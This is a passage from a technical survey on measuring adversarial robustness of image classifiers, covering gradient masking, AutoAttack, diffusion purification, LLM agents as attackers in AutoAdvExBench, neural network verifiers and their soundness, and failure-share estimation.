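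*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence worked against both FGSM and the attack on which it was first tested. The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) modified a standard attack by shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two other minor changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels (about 37 of 784). Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), said the defence was claimed to reduce attack success from 95% to 0.5%. It introduced three attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

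Masking was still common two years later. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of these completely and one partially, within the limits the defenders had set.

Some of the defences process the image before classification with a step that has no usable gradient. Rounding each pixel to one of 16 brightness levels is one such step, because a very small change to a pixel usually does not affect the rounded value. Athalye and colleagues' Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) runs the real step on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the step barely changes the image, the approximation can return its input unchanged. Using the approximation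 in both directions works far less well, because the attack then optimises against a different network.

Other defences transformed the input at random, so a gradient from one run could point the wrong way for the next. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) addresses this by averaging the gradient over many random draws. A third group ran a network repeatedly on its own output, and the gradient vanished or exploded over the long chain of runs. The attack on these defences searched over a different set of variables so that it did not need to pass a gradient back through the chain.

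Of the nine defences, the PGD-based adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues was the most robust among those without masking. It had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack at an L∞ limit of 0.031.

### AutoAttack and the RobustBench protocol

Athalye and colleagues fitted their attacks to each defence by hand, which takes time and skill. Croce and Hein wanted a minimum test that needed no tuning. They found that evaluations could give misleading results even when researchers had tried to follow the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues.

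"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks" attributes some PGD failures to the fixed step size. It introduces Auto-PGD (APGD), which starts with a step of 2ε, where ε is the maximum perturbation size, and adjusts the step at set checks (steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run). APGD halves the step if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best image so far. APGD with the cross-entropy loss beat the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 networks trained for L∞ robustness.

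To deal with scaled-up scores, they introduced the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. With the class scores sorted as $f_{(1)} \ge f_{(2)} \ge f_{(3)}$ and so on, it is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{f_y - \max_{i \ne y} f_i}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}}$$

For scores of 5.0, 4.5 and 3.0 with the first class correct, the DLR is −0.5/2.0 = −0.25. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 doesn't change it. The formula requires at least three classes, so the two-class example needs the plain margin or a modified DLR.

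AutoAttack combines four attacks and runs them in this order, each only on images that the earlier ones failed to break:

1. APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 steps.
2. APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB, a minimum-distance attack, aimed at the same nine classes.
4. Square Attack, with 5,000 queries per image.

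Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for the other it was 0.03 percentage points higher. The gap was over 10 points for 13 networks and over 30 for eight. None of the attacks in AutoAttack was reliable by itself. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under cross-entropy APGD but 0% under the DLR version. Another kept its full clean accuracy of 79.28% under FAB, while Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%.

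Square Attack did at least as well as every gradient-based part on all nine MNIST networks. For the network that Mądry and colleagues trained at 0.3, accuracy was 90.57% under both APGD versions and 88.56% under Square Attack. A tester working on MNIST should therefore not rely on PGD alone, even for a well-known adversarially trained network.

RobustBench, which Bunzel describes as the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, makes this test a public protocol. Croce and colleagues accept only networks that suit AutoAttack. A network must give the same output on every run, have gradients that are generally non-zero, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Entrants must have a public paper and supply their weights, and the organisers run AutoAttack themselves. They list any entry without weights as unverified and may later remove it.

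The ranking also shows the lowest robust accuracy from any other attack, because a fixed test encourages defences that happen to beat it. AutoAttack raises a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, because the true robust accuracy may be lower still. For the network that resisted FAB, the original paper reported 52.4%, AutoAttack found 18.50%, and 30 restarts of Square Attack lowered it to 7.40%. Eight of the nine MNIST networks would very likely have triggered the same warning.

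### When adversarial training masks gradients

Adversarial training has the best record among defences, but it can also produce masking by chance. TRADES is a popular version that trains the network to be accurate on clean images and to give similar outputs for a clean image and its perturbed copy. A weight, β, sets how much that similarity counts. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, compared two training runs on CIFAR-100, a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The runs differed only in their random seeds.

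| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| Ten-step PGD | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Square Attack alone | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

A developer who used ten-step PGD to choose between these networks would pick the unstable one, which has about half the other's robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues repeated the training ten times at each of several settings. They counted a run as unstable if PGD accuracy was at least eight points above Square Attack accuracy. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable at 128 images per training step, seven at 256 and none at 512. With β = 1, every run was unstable at all three sizes. With β = 6, one of the 30 runs was unstable. Lower learning rates also reduced instability. A good result from one training run therefore does not carry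 over to a retrained copy, even if the code is the same, although TRADES is not unsound in general.

They also used a measure of whether PGD has finished its search, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

$$\text{FOSC}(x^{(k)}) = \max_{x' \text{ allowed}} \; (x' - x^{(k)}) \cdot \nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)$$

FOSC is the largest further rise in the loss that the current gradient predicts for any allowed move. A value near zero means that the gradient predicts almost no further rise. In the unstable runs, FOSC jumped during training while PGD accuracy hardly changed. However, FOSC does not detect the kind of masking in the 784-pixel example. The gradient there is zero, so FOSC is also zero, and the failed attack appears to have finished. A tester who uses FOSC therefore also needs to count zero gradients.

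### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model is a network that generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Purification is a defence that adds random noise to an input, removes it with a diffusion model and then passes the result to a classifier. This is meant to remove the perturbation along with the noise. The defence is hard to attack and test because its computation is very long and involves randomness.

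Early tests avoided the long computation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) reports that most defenders regarded BPDA as the strongest attack, since it needs no gradient from the purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that they were mistaken because BPDA's approximate gradient, which assumes that output equals input, doesn't match what diffusion purifiers do. The assumption is a good approximation for blurring and JPEG compression, which leave a clean image almost unchanged, but diffusion purifiers make large changes even to clean images.

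*ADBM* (2024) recommends running projected gradient descent (PGD) with the full gradient, recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them, and using many steps and many random draws. Estimates of robust accuracy fell as tests improved. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the original claims were too high when re-tested, and that robust accuracy was 45.83% in one re-test.

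Even that was probably too high. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in every earlier program for computing the full gradient. In one case, rounding made the diffusion model run at slightly different time settings in the forward and backward passes. Earlier attacks also averaged over too few random draws, while Kassis and colleagues used up to 128.

They also object to how testers scored the result. Most earlier studies purified the final attacked image once and checked the label. If an attacked image fails in 20% of purifications, using ten checks instead of one raises the chance of exposing the failure from 20% to 89%. With corrected gradients and repeated checks, robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a similar worst-case figure of 14.1% after 100 PGD steps, for a weaker purifier with nine diffusion steps. Its successful attack on diffusion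 purification took two days on two high-end A100 processors.

Counting an image as a failure if any of ten purifications fails makes sense when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, but it exaggerates the risk when the attacker has only one attempt. It also counts failures caused by ordinary randomness. A clean image that fails in 5% of purifications will fail at least once in ten about 40% of the time. The tester should therefore report clean accuracy under the same rule, along with the average failure rate per purification.

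Researchers still disagree about the best attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that averaging gradients over all random draws can pull the search in conflicting directions, and they attack selected vulnerable purifications instead. Kassis and colleagues reply that standard attacks do better when the gradients are computed correctly, and that the DiffHammer code computes them incorrectly. Both groups agree that a single check understates the risk. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gives a reason to expect measured robustness to fall further. When the attacker knew the defence's random draws in advance, the purifier could not remove the perturbation, so much of the apparent robustness came from the attacker not knowing the draws.

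Kassis and colleagues also report robustness of about 0% under smooth changes spread over many neighbouring pixels, even when the classifier takes a majority vote over several purified copies. *TARO* (2026) measured 0.0% for two standard CIFAR-10 purifiers under this attack. The paper's own defence did better, but that result still needs an independent test. The attack limits a perceptual measure of the difference between images, not the L∞ distance, so these results are not directly comparable with accuracies at 8/255. Larger changes of this kind also need a separate check that the image's correct label has not changed.

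### Language-model agents as attackers

Fitting an attack to an unusual defence still takes an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents, meaning language models that can run code and read the results, can do it. An agent gets the defence's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed versions that fool the defence. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research code and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the original images, which a program can check.

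The paper splits the job into four steps. The best agent on real code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a standard form, obtained a usable gradient for 22, made FGSM work on 13 and made PGD work on 11, a success rate of 21%. On the simplified defences it broke 13 of 24. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of those but did worse on real code, where the paper reports six successes in one place and nine in another.

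No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. The agents also had trouble with defences that masked gradients. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a made-up gradient that summed the input pixels. When a gradient existed but did not lead towards an adversarial example, the agent never found the right fix.

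These results date from March 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now, because much stronger models have appeared since. The attempts cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, and a program can verify any adversarial example an agent finds, so a tester can add an agent to the standard attacks at little cost. If the agent finds nothing, that is only weak evidence of robustness.

### Warning signs and how to check them

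Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking, which form the first five rows of this table. The other three rows follow from the cases above.

| Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|
| FGSM finds more failures than PGD | Plot the loss at each PGD step; try smaller steps and more restarts |
| A query-only attack breaks images that survived gradient attacks | Run Square Attack on the survivors, then repeat it with more restarts |
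| Random sampling finds failures that PGD missed | Draw 100,000 or more random changes within the limit around some of the surviving images |
| Accuracy stays above zero with no effective limit | Set the L∞ limit to 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, which allows any image at all |
| Accuracy stops falling, or rises, as ε grows | Start each search from the failures found at smaller limits |
| Many gradient entries are exactly zero | Count them; divide the scores by 10, 100 and 1,000 and attack again |
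| Cross-entropy and margin attacks give very different results | Run both and count an image as failed if either succeeds |
| Results change from run to run on the same images | Average gradients over more random draws until accuracy stops falling, and score each image repeatedly |

The absence of these signs does not prove that the gradients are sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that inject random noise into the network. They found that researchers were treating the five original signs as a sufficient test, although the signs do not cover every case of masking. If a defence includes an unusual step, the tester still needs an attack designed for that step.

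The tester can also check the attack program by running it on an ordinarily trained network where it finds many failures, then multiplying the network's scores by 1,000 and running the same attack again. The multiplication doesn't change which images the network misclassifies, so if the second run finds clearly fewer failures, the attack depends on the scale of the scores and will overestimate the robustness of any network with very large scores.

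## Proving how far each image is from failure

A verifier can settle what a failed attack leaves open, because it reasons about all the allowed changes to an image together instead of trying them one at a time. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, define the task using the margin $m(x)$, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. For a seed image $x_0$ and an L∞ limit of ε, the verifier has to prove that

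$$m(x) > 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

A run can end with a proof, with an image that breaks the condition (a counterexample), or with no answer, usually because time or memory ran out. A proof covers one network, one seed image and one limit, so proofs for 95 test images do not guarantee anything about the next image the network receives.

### Interval bounds on a two-pixel network

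A network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand:

$$h_1 = \text{relu}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \text{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1), \quad m = h_1 - 2h_2 + 0.1$$

The function relu replaces negative numbers with zero. For the image (0.6, 0.4), $h_1$ is 0.2, $h_2$ is 0 and the margin is 0.3, so the network classifies it correctly.

Interval bounds are the simplest method of proof. The verifier computes the lowest and highest values each quantity can take, layer by layer. With ε = 0.05, $x_1$ lies between 0.55 and 0.65 and $x_2$ between 0.35 and 0.45. Then $x_1 - x_2$ lies between 0.10 and 0.30, and so does $h_1$. The sum $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ lies between −0.10 and 0.10, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.10. The lowest margin consistent with these ranges is 0.10 − 2 × 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.

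A proof of robustness requires a number above zero, so this result doesn't show whether a failure exists. $h_1$ falls to 0.10 only at (0.55, 0.45), and $h_2$ rises to 0.10 only at (0.65, 0.45). No image produces both values, but interval bounds treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ as if they could vary independently.

### Branch and bound

A ReLU unit is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. If the verifier fixes the state of every unit, the network becomes linear, and finding its lowest margin is easy. So the verifier can split the problem into cases.

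If $h_2$ is inactive, the margin is $h_1 + 0.1$, which is at least 0.2. If $h_2$ is active, the margin is

$$(x_1 - x_2) - 2(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.1 = 2.1 - x_1 - 3x_2$$

This is lowest at (0.65, 0.45), where it equals 0.1. The margin is therefore at least 0.1 for every allowed change, so the network is robust at this image for ε = 0.05.

The unit $h_1$ is always active because $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 0.10 throughout, so the verifier did not need to split on it. Only units that can switch state within the limit require a split, but $n$ of them can produce up to $2^n$ cases, which is over a billion for 30 units. Branch and bound avoids most of these cases. It computes a quick bound for each case it considers, drops the case if the bound is positive, and splits it further if not.

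The verifier needs fewer splits when its bounds are tighter. Instead of a fixed range for $h_2$, it can use a straight line as an upper bound. When its input is between −0.10 and 0.10, $h_2$ never exceeds $0.5(x_1 + x_2 - 1) + 0.05$. Substituting this into the margin gives $m \ge 1 - 2x_2$, which is at least 0.1, so here the linear bound achieves the same result without a split. In a deep network, the gaps between the units and their lines add up over the layers, so the verifier usually has to split as well.

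Interval and linear bounds are incomplete methods when used alone, because they can fail to give an answer however long they run. They are still sound, which means that a positive lower bound proves the network is robust, as *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) explains. A complete method, such as branch and bound on a ReLU network, always finds a proof or a counterexample if it runs to the end, but it may return no answer if a time limit stops it first.

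### Closing in on the critical ε

The worst change to the image (0.6, 0.4) raises both pixels by the full ε, which gives a margin of 0.3 − 4ε. The margin reaches zero at the critical value, ε = 0.075. Interval bounds guarantee a margin of only 0.3 − 6ε, so they prove robustness only for ε below 0.05.

An attack can err in the other direction by missing a failure. At (0.6, 0.4) the input to $h_2$ is zero, and most programs set the slope of relu to zero there. FGSM therefore lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ by the same amount. This keeps $h_2$ at zero and the margin at 0.1 or more, so FGSM finds no failure at any ε.

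Nobody has a formula for a real network's lowest margin, so the tester can only run the verifier on one ε at a time. A binary search keeps the number of runs small by always testing the middle of the remaining range. For example, if an attack has already found a failure within 0.128, the search starts with the range from 0 to 0.128 and tests 0.064 first.

| Tested ε | Lowest margin | Verifier's answer | Remaining range for the critical ε |
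|---|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 0.044 | proof | 0.064 to 0.128 |
| 0.096 | −0.084 | counterexample | 0.064 to 0.096 |
| 0.080 | −0.020 | counterexample | 0.064 to 0.080 |
| 0.072 | 0.012 | proof | 0.072 to 0.080 |
| 0.076 | −0.004 | counterexample | 0.072 to 0.076 |
| 0.074 | 0.004 | proof | 0.074 to 0.076 |

After six queries, the tester can report 0.074 as a proven lower bound, at most 0.002 below the true value. If the query at 0.072 had timed out, the tester would have had to try nearby values and might have ended with a much wider range.

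### The first exact result on MNIST

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) brought complete verification to networks of a useful size. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU network, these variables can record whether each unit is active (1) or inactive (0), and everything else is linear. The solver looks for the smallest change to an image that causes a misclassification.

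Their verifier found this smallest change 100 to 1,000 times faster than the best earlier one, and it could handle networks with over 100,000 ReLU units. For one MNIST classifier with an L∞ limit of 0.1, it found an adversarial example for 4.38% of the images and proved that none existed for the rest, so the robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%. The verifier also found more adversarial examples than a strong gradient-based attack.

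*How to tell whether machine-learning systems are robust enough* (Matheson, 2019) quotes Matthias Hein, who later co-authored AutoAttack, as saying this mattered because almost all earlier defences "could be broken again". Hein's group had used the method to confirm that its own networks were robust. The MNIST result applies to a limit of 0.1, a third of the usual 0.3, and verification generally gets harder as the limit grows.

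### The distribution of critical ε

Robust accuracy reduces the results to one number at one limit. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) instead estimated the critical ε of each image and studied how the values were distributed. They used 12 fully connected MNIST networks from earlier verification studies, all with ordinary training. The networks had 42,000 to 2.9 million parameters and clean accuracies of 75.7% to 99.6%.

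The experiments used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, leaving out any that a network misclassified. This gave 2,301 pairs of a network and an image. The search for each pair ranged over 200 values of ε, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, with a limit of one processor hour per query.

They ran queries at two values of ε at a time. A proof of robustness at the larger ε also covers the smaller one, and a counterexample at the smaller ε also rules out robustness at the larger one, so either result makes the other query unnecessary. On the training images, this cut the average waiting time per image from 2.7 hours to 1.9, although the total processor time rose from 2.8 hours to 3.5. When a query gave no answer, they recorded the largest ε at which they had proved robustness, so every reported value is a lower bound. A query near the critical ε gave no answer for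 only 61 of the 2,301 pairs.

Two of the networks illustrate what a single robust accuracy figure doesn't measure. Clean accuracy is for the test set, and all other figures are for the training images that the given network classified correctly.

| | Smaller network (669,000 parameters) | Larger network (2.9 million parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 99.6% | 94.1% |
| Lowest critical ε | 0.013 | 0.005 |
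| Mean critical ε | 0.042 | 0.073 |
| Share robust at ε = 0.012 | 100% | 93% |
| Share robust at ε = 0.04 | 49% | 66% |

The smaller network is better at a limit of 0.012 (about three grey levels), but the larger one is better at 0.04 (about ten grey levels). This is still true if misclassified images count as failures. The smaller network then scores about 99% against the larger one's 86% at the first limit, and about 49% against 61% at the second. A tester who measured only one of these limits would not see that the ranking reverses. The distribution shows where the two curves cross and which images are weakest, so the tester can inspect those images individually.

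Each image's distance from failure also shows how narrowly it passed, which robust accuracy does not. Suppose two networks each have a robust accuracy of 90% on 100 images at ε = 0.05. In one network, all 90 robust images could fail at 0.055, while in the other they could withstand 0.2.

### Whether the distribution generalises

A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, giving many small values and a long tail of large ones. Bosman and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves, and found no significant departure from this shape for 11 of the 12 networks. If the shape held in general, a tester could verify 100 images and predict the share of unseen images that fail at any ε.

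The evidence for a log-normal shape is thin. With about 100 images per network, the test can easily miss a moderate misfit. When Bosman and colleagues took 400 further training images for five of the networks, the distributions closely resembled the earlier ones, but the test no longer supported a log-normal shape. They attribute this to the test being too strict with large samples and with values on a grid. A simpler explanation is that the log-normal curve is only an approximation, and more data revealed the difference. An approximation can be good in the middle and poor at the low end, where the least robust images are, so the fitted curve is not a reliable way to estimate rare failures.

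Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between training and test images for any of the 12 networks, and conclude that training images are enough for judging a network's overall robustness. But the mean critical ε was lower on the test images for ten networks and equal for the other two. Nearly the same 100 test images were used for every network, so that set may have been slightly harder. Using test images takes no more work and avoids having to rely on this comparison.

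Images that were fragile for one network were often, but not always, fragile for another. Bosman and colleagues measured this with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the images rank in the same order for both networks and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The average over all pairs of networks was 0.55 on training images, ranging from 0.18 to 0.82, and 0.39 on test images. One pair had a correlation of 0.74 on training images and 0.27 on test images. A list of fragile images from one network is therefore a reasonable place to start when testing another, but it will miss many of the second network's weak points.

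### The cost beyond simple MNIST networks

The searches for the 12 networks took 8,132 processor hours. Networks that are more robust, or that classify colour photographs, were much harder to verify. For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Bosman and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, a faster verifier that runs on graphics processors. They allowed one hour per query and tested values of ε in steps of one grey level. The table gives their results for some of the networks on test images. "No answer at all" means that every query for an image failed. "Unresolved range" means that at least one query failed between the largest ε with a proof and the smallest with a counterexample. The average gap between those two values excludes images with no answer at all.

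| Network | Training | No answer at all | Unresolved range | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | ordinary | 0% | 19.4% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, fully connected | adversarial (PGD) | 0% | 31.2% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, convolutional | adversarial (PGD, 0.3) | 0% | 100% | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | ordinary | 29.8% | 43.9% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | adversarial (PGD) | 61.7% | 29.8% | 0.023 |
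| GTSRB, fully connected | ordinary | 0% | 25.0% | 0.005 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | adversarial (PGD) | 0% | 100% | 0.048 |

A gap of 0.048 is about 12 grey levels, wider than the customary limit of 8 for colour images. With a gap that wide, the search cannot show whether a typical image is robust at that limit. For this reason, Bosman and colleagues excluded the CIFAR-10 networks and the convolutional GTSRB networks from further analysis. The hardware may be partly responsible. The graphics cards had just 11 GB of memory each, and on the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network in the table, 4,223 queries ended in errors and only 93 in time-outs.

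Adversarial training raised the critical ε where it could be measured. For the larger MNIST network from the earlier comparison, training with PGD raised the mean critical ε on test images from 0.073 to 0.290, but clean accuracy fell from 94.1% to 78.2%. The distribution of critical ε leaves out misclassified images, so a tester has to report clean accuracy alongside it.

Developers can also make a network easier to verify through certified training, which uses provable bounds during training to keep the verifier's bounds tight later. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of such networks. The verifier α,β-CROWN checked each network on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 83.54% and a proven robust accuracy of 66.04% at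 2/255. The verifier timed out on 6.58% of the images, so the true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62%.

A wider version of the same network had a proven accuracy of 60.28%, but verification timed out on 14.33% of the images, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%. The wider network may therefore be no less robust, despite its lower proven accuracy.

Proven robustness comes with lower accuracy. At 8/255, the better of two certified networks had 35.49% proven robust accuracy and 57.19% clean accuracy. The best network in Bunzel's collection reached 75.28% robust accuracy at the same limit, but that figure is an upper bound from attacks, so the two robust accuracies are not directly comparable.

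### The verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and eleven submitted tools in 2026. The organisers ran all the tools themselves on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, an incorrect result cost 150, and a time-out scored zero. The organisers then rescaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. These are the five leading tools in the main track:

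| Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | none listed |

The best tools again combined linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. Vibecheck's developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning an AI model wrote much of the code from plain-language instructions. Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955 incorrect results. Not all incorrect results are false proofs, because the count includes counterexamples that a tool claimed but did not supply.

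Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it once. The organisers of the 2026 competition did this with a fixed program and required the input to lie exactly within the limit. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions had allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could claim to refute it with an image slightly outside the limit, and both could count as correct. They also warn that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers, so a result with a margin very close to zero can change from one machine to another.

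A false proof is much harder to detect. If one tool reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, the proof may be correct, or every tool may have missed the failure. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs of every property in one benchmark, but the organisers later found the result unsound.

### Testing the verifiers themselves

Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench to expose false proofs. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points while resisting attacks everywhere else nearby, then kept only the points that strong attacks missed, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. The attacks included AutoAttack and PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. In the two networks where they measured the distance, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, which helps explain why the attacks missed them. The benchmark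 mixes these cases with ordinary ones so that developers cannot assume every property is false.

Three established verifiers reported some properties as proven even though the hidden counterexamples showed they were false. On one network with an average-pooling layer, which replaces small blocks of values with their mean, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported all nine false properties as proven in one of their two modes. The error came from auto_LiRPA, a software package both verifiers use, which treated the blocks as if they never overlapped. Its developers have since fixed it. The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for a network with a different activation function and for two small vision transformers, a newer type of image network. The cause of that error remains unknown.

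Agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code. Most networks in the benchmark triggered no false proofs, so these tools are usually right, but unusual layer types warrant extra checks. A tester can run the verifier on benchmark networks with the same layers, and can also run strong attacks below each proven ε. Any adversarial example found there exposes an error in the verifier or the test set-up. According to Ladner and colleagues, a longer-term goal for the competition is to require tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

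### CLEVER and the difference between a bound and an estimate

In 2018, a team at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab proposed the CLEVER score for networks too large to verify. If the margin at an image is $m$ and cannot fall faster than a rate $L$ as the perturbation grows, the image is provably safe up to a distance of $m/L$. Because the exact maximum rate is hard to compute, CLEVER estimates it by measuring the gradient at many random points near the image and applying the statistics of extreme values.

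In the two-pixel network, the relevant rate for L∞ changes is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This is 4 where $h_2$ is active and 2 where $h_1$ is active and $h_2$ is not. The margin is 0.3, so the higher rate gives 0.3/4 = 0.075, which is exactly the critical ε. Half of the nearby points have $h_2$ active, so random sampling will find this rate. If the steeper region took up only a millionth of the neighbourhood, a few thousand samples would almost certainly miss it. The score would then be about 0.15, twice the distance a valid proof could guarantee.

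Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, made the general objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed that gradient masking makes the score too high. For example, a step that rounds pixel values has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so judging by the sampled gradients, the margin never falls.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, so very large scores do not cause the vanishing gradients that defeat a cross-entropy attack. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 multiplies both $m$ and $L$ by 1,000, so $m/L$ does not change. The reply also argues that sampling many random points helps escape small areas with misleading gradients, and it treats steps without a usable gradient as a separate case. These points answer part of the objection about masking, but sampling still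 cannot rule out a steeper area that no sample reached. A tester can use CLEVER to roughly compare networks that no verifier can handle, as long as the test record does not list the score as a proven distance.

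## Measuring how much of a neighbourhood fails

An image's critical ε is its distance from the nearest failure. It does not measure what fraction of inputs at that distance fail, which could be one in three or one in a trillion. A product that faces sensor noise but no attacker can tolerate a failure rate of one in a trillion, but not one in three.

### One adversarial example and its surroundings

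The 784-pixel linear classifier shows how far apart the two measurements can be. Its margin is 0.5, each pixel has a weight of +0.02 or −0.02, and an attack flips the label at an ε of about 0.032. Suppose that random noise replaces the attack and changes each pixel independently by an amount drawn uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. The change to one pixel has a standard deviation of $0.1/\sqrt{3}$, so the standard deviation of the margin is

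$$0.02 \times \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{3}} \times \sqrt{784} \approx 0.032$$

Under uniform noise with a limit of 0.1, the margin has to fall by 0.5, or about 15 standard deviations, before the label flips. If we ignore the limits on pixel values, the chance of this is below $10^{-50}$. Yet an attack with the same limit brings the margin down to about −1.07, far past the boundary. To cause an error in 1% of cases, uniform noise would need a limit of about 0.66, which is about 21 times the limit the attack needs to flip the label.

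Most neural networks are continuous, so a small enough change to the input changes the scores only slightly. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) use this in *𝜀-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* to show that every adversarial example for such a network is surrounded by other inputs that also fail. But the region of failing inputs can be so small that random noise never reaches it.

They also found the reverse case, where the network misclassifies the original image but classifies nearly all the images around it correctly. For a CIFAR-10 network called RegNetX, they took every misclassified test image and added uniform noise of up to 53 grey levels per value. For 4.18% of these images, their test put the error rate on the noisy versions below 1%. A single failure, whether found by an attack or already in the test set, is therefore poor evidence of how much of its neighbourhood fails.

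### The failure share depends on the distribution

Written as a formula, the failure share of an image $x$ with correct label $y$ is

$$\text{failure share}(x) = P_{\delta \sim D}\left(\hat{y}(x + \delta) \neq y\right)$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $D$ is the distribution from which the tester draws the perturbation δ. A limit on the size of δ does not determine $D$. Suppose 600 of the linear classifier's weights are positive and 184 are negative. Independent noise of up to 0.1 per pixel still almost never flips the label. If every pixel instead changes by the same random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the negative weights cancel 184 of the positive ones, leaving 416. The label then flips whenever the image darkens by more than 0.5/(416 × 0.02), or 0.06. That happens 20% of the time, although the L∞ limit is the same as for the independent noise.

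The effect is smaller but still clear when only the shape of the pixel noise changes. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 0.1. The average failure share was 38% for uniform noise, 56% for Gaussian noise and 57% for Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than Gaussian noise before the limit is applied. A failure share is therefore meaningless unless the report names the distribution, just as ε is meaningless without a named distance. If nobody has recorded the noise that will occur in use, the tester can report the share for several plausible distributions, but none of these figures predicts the product's failure rate in use.

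### Plain sampling

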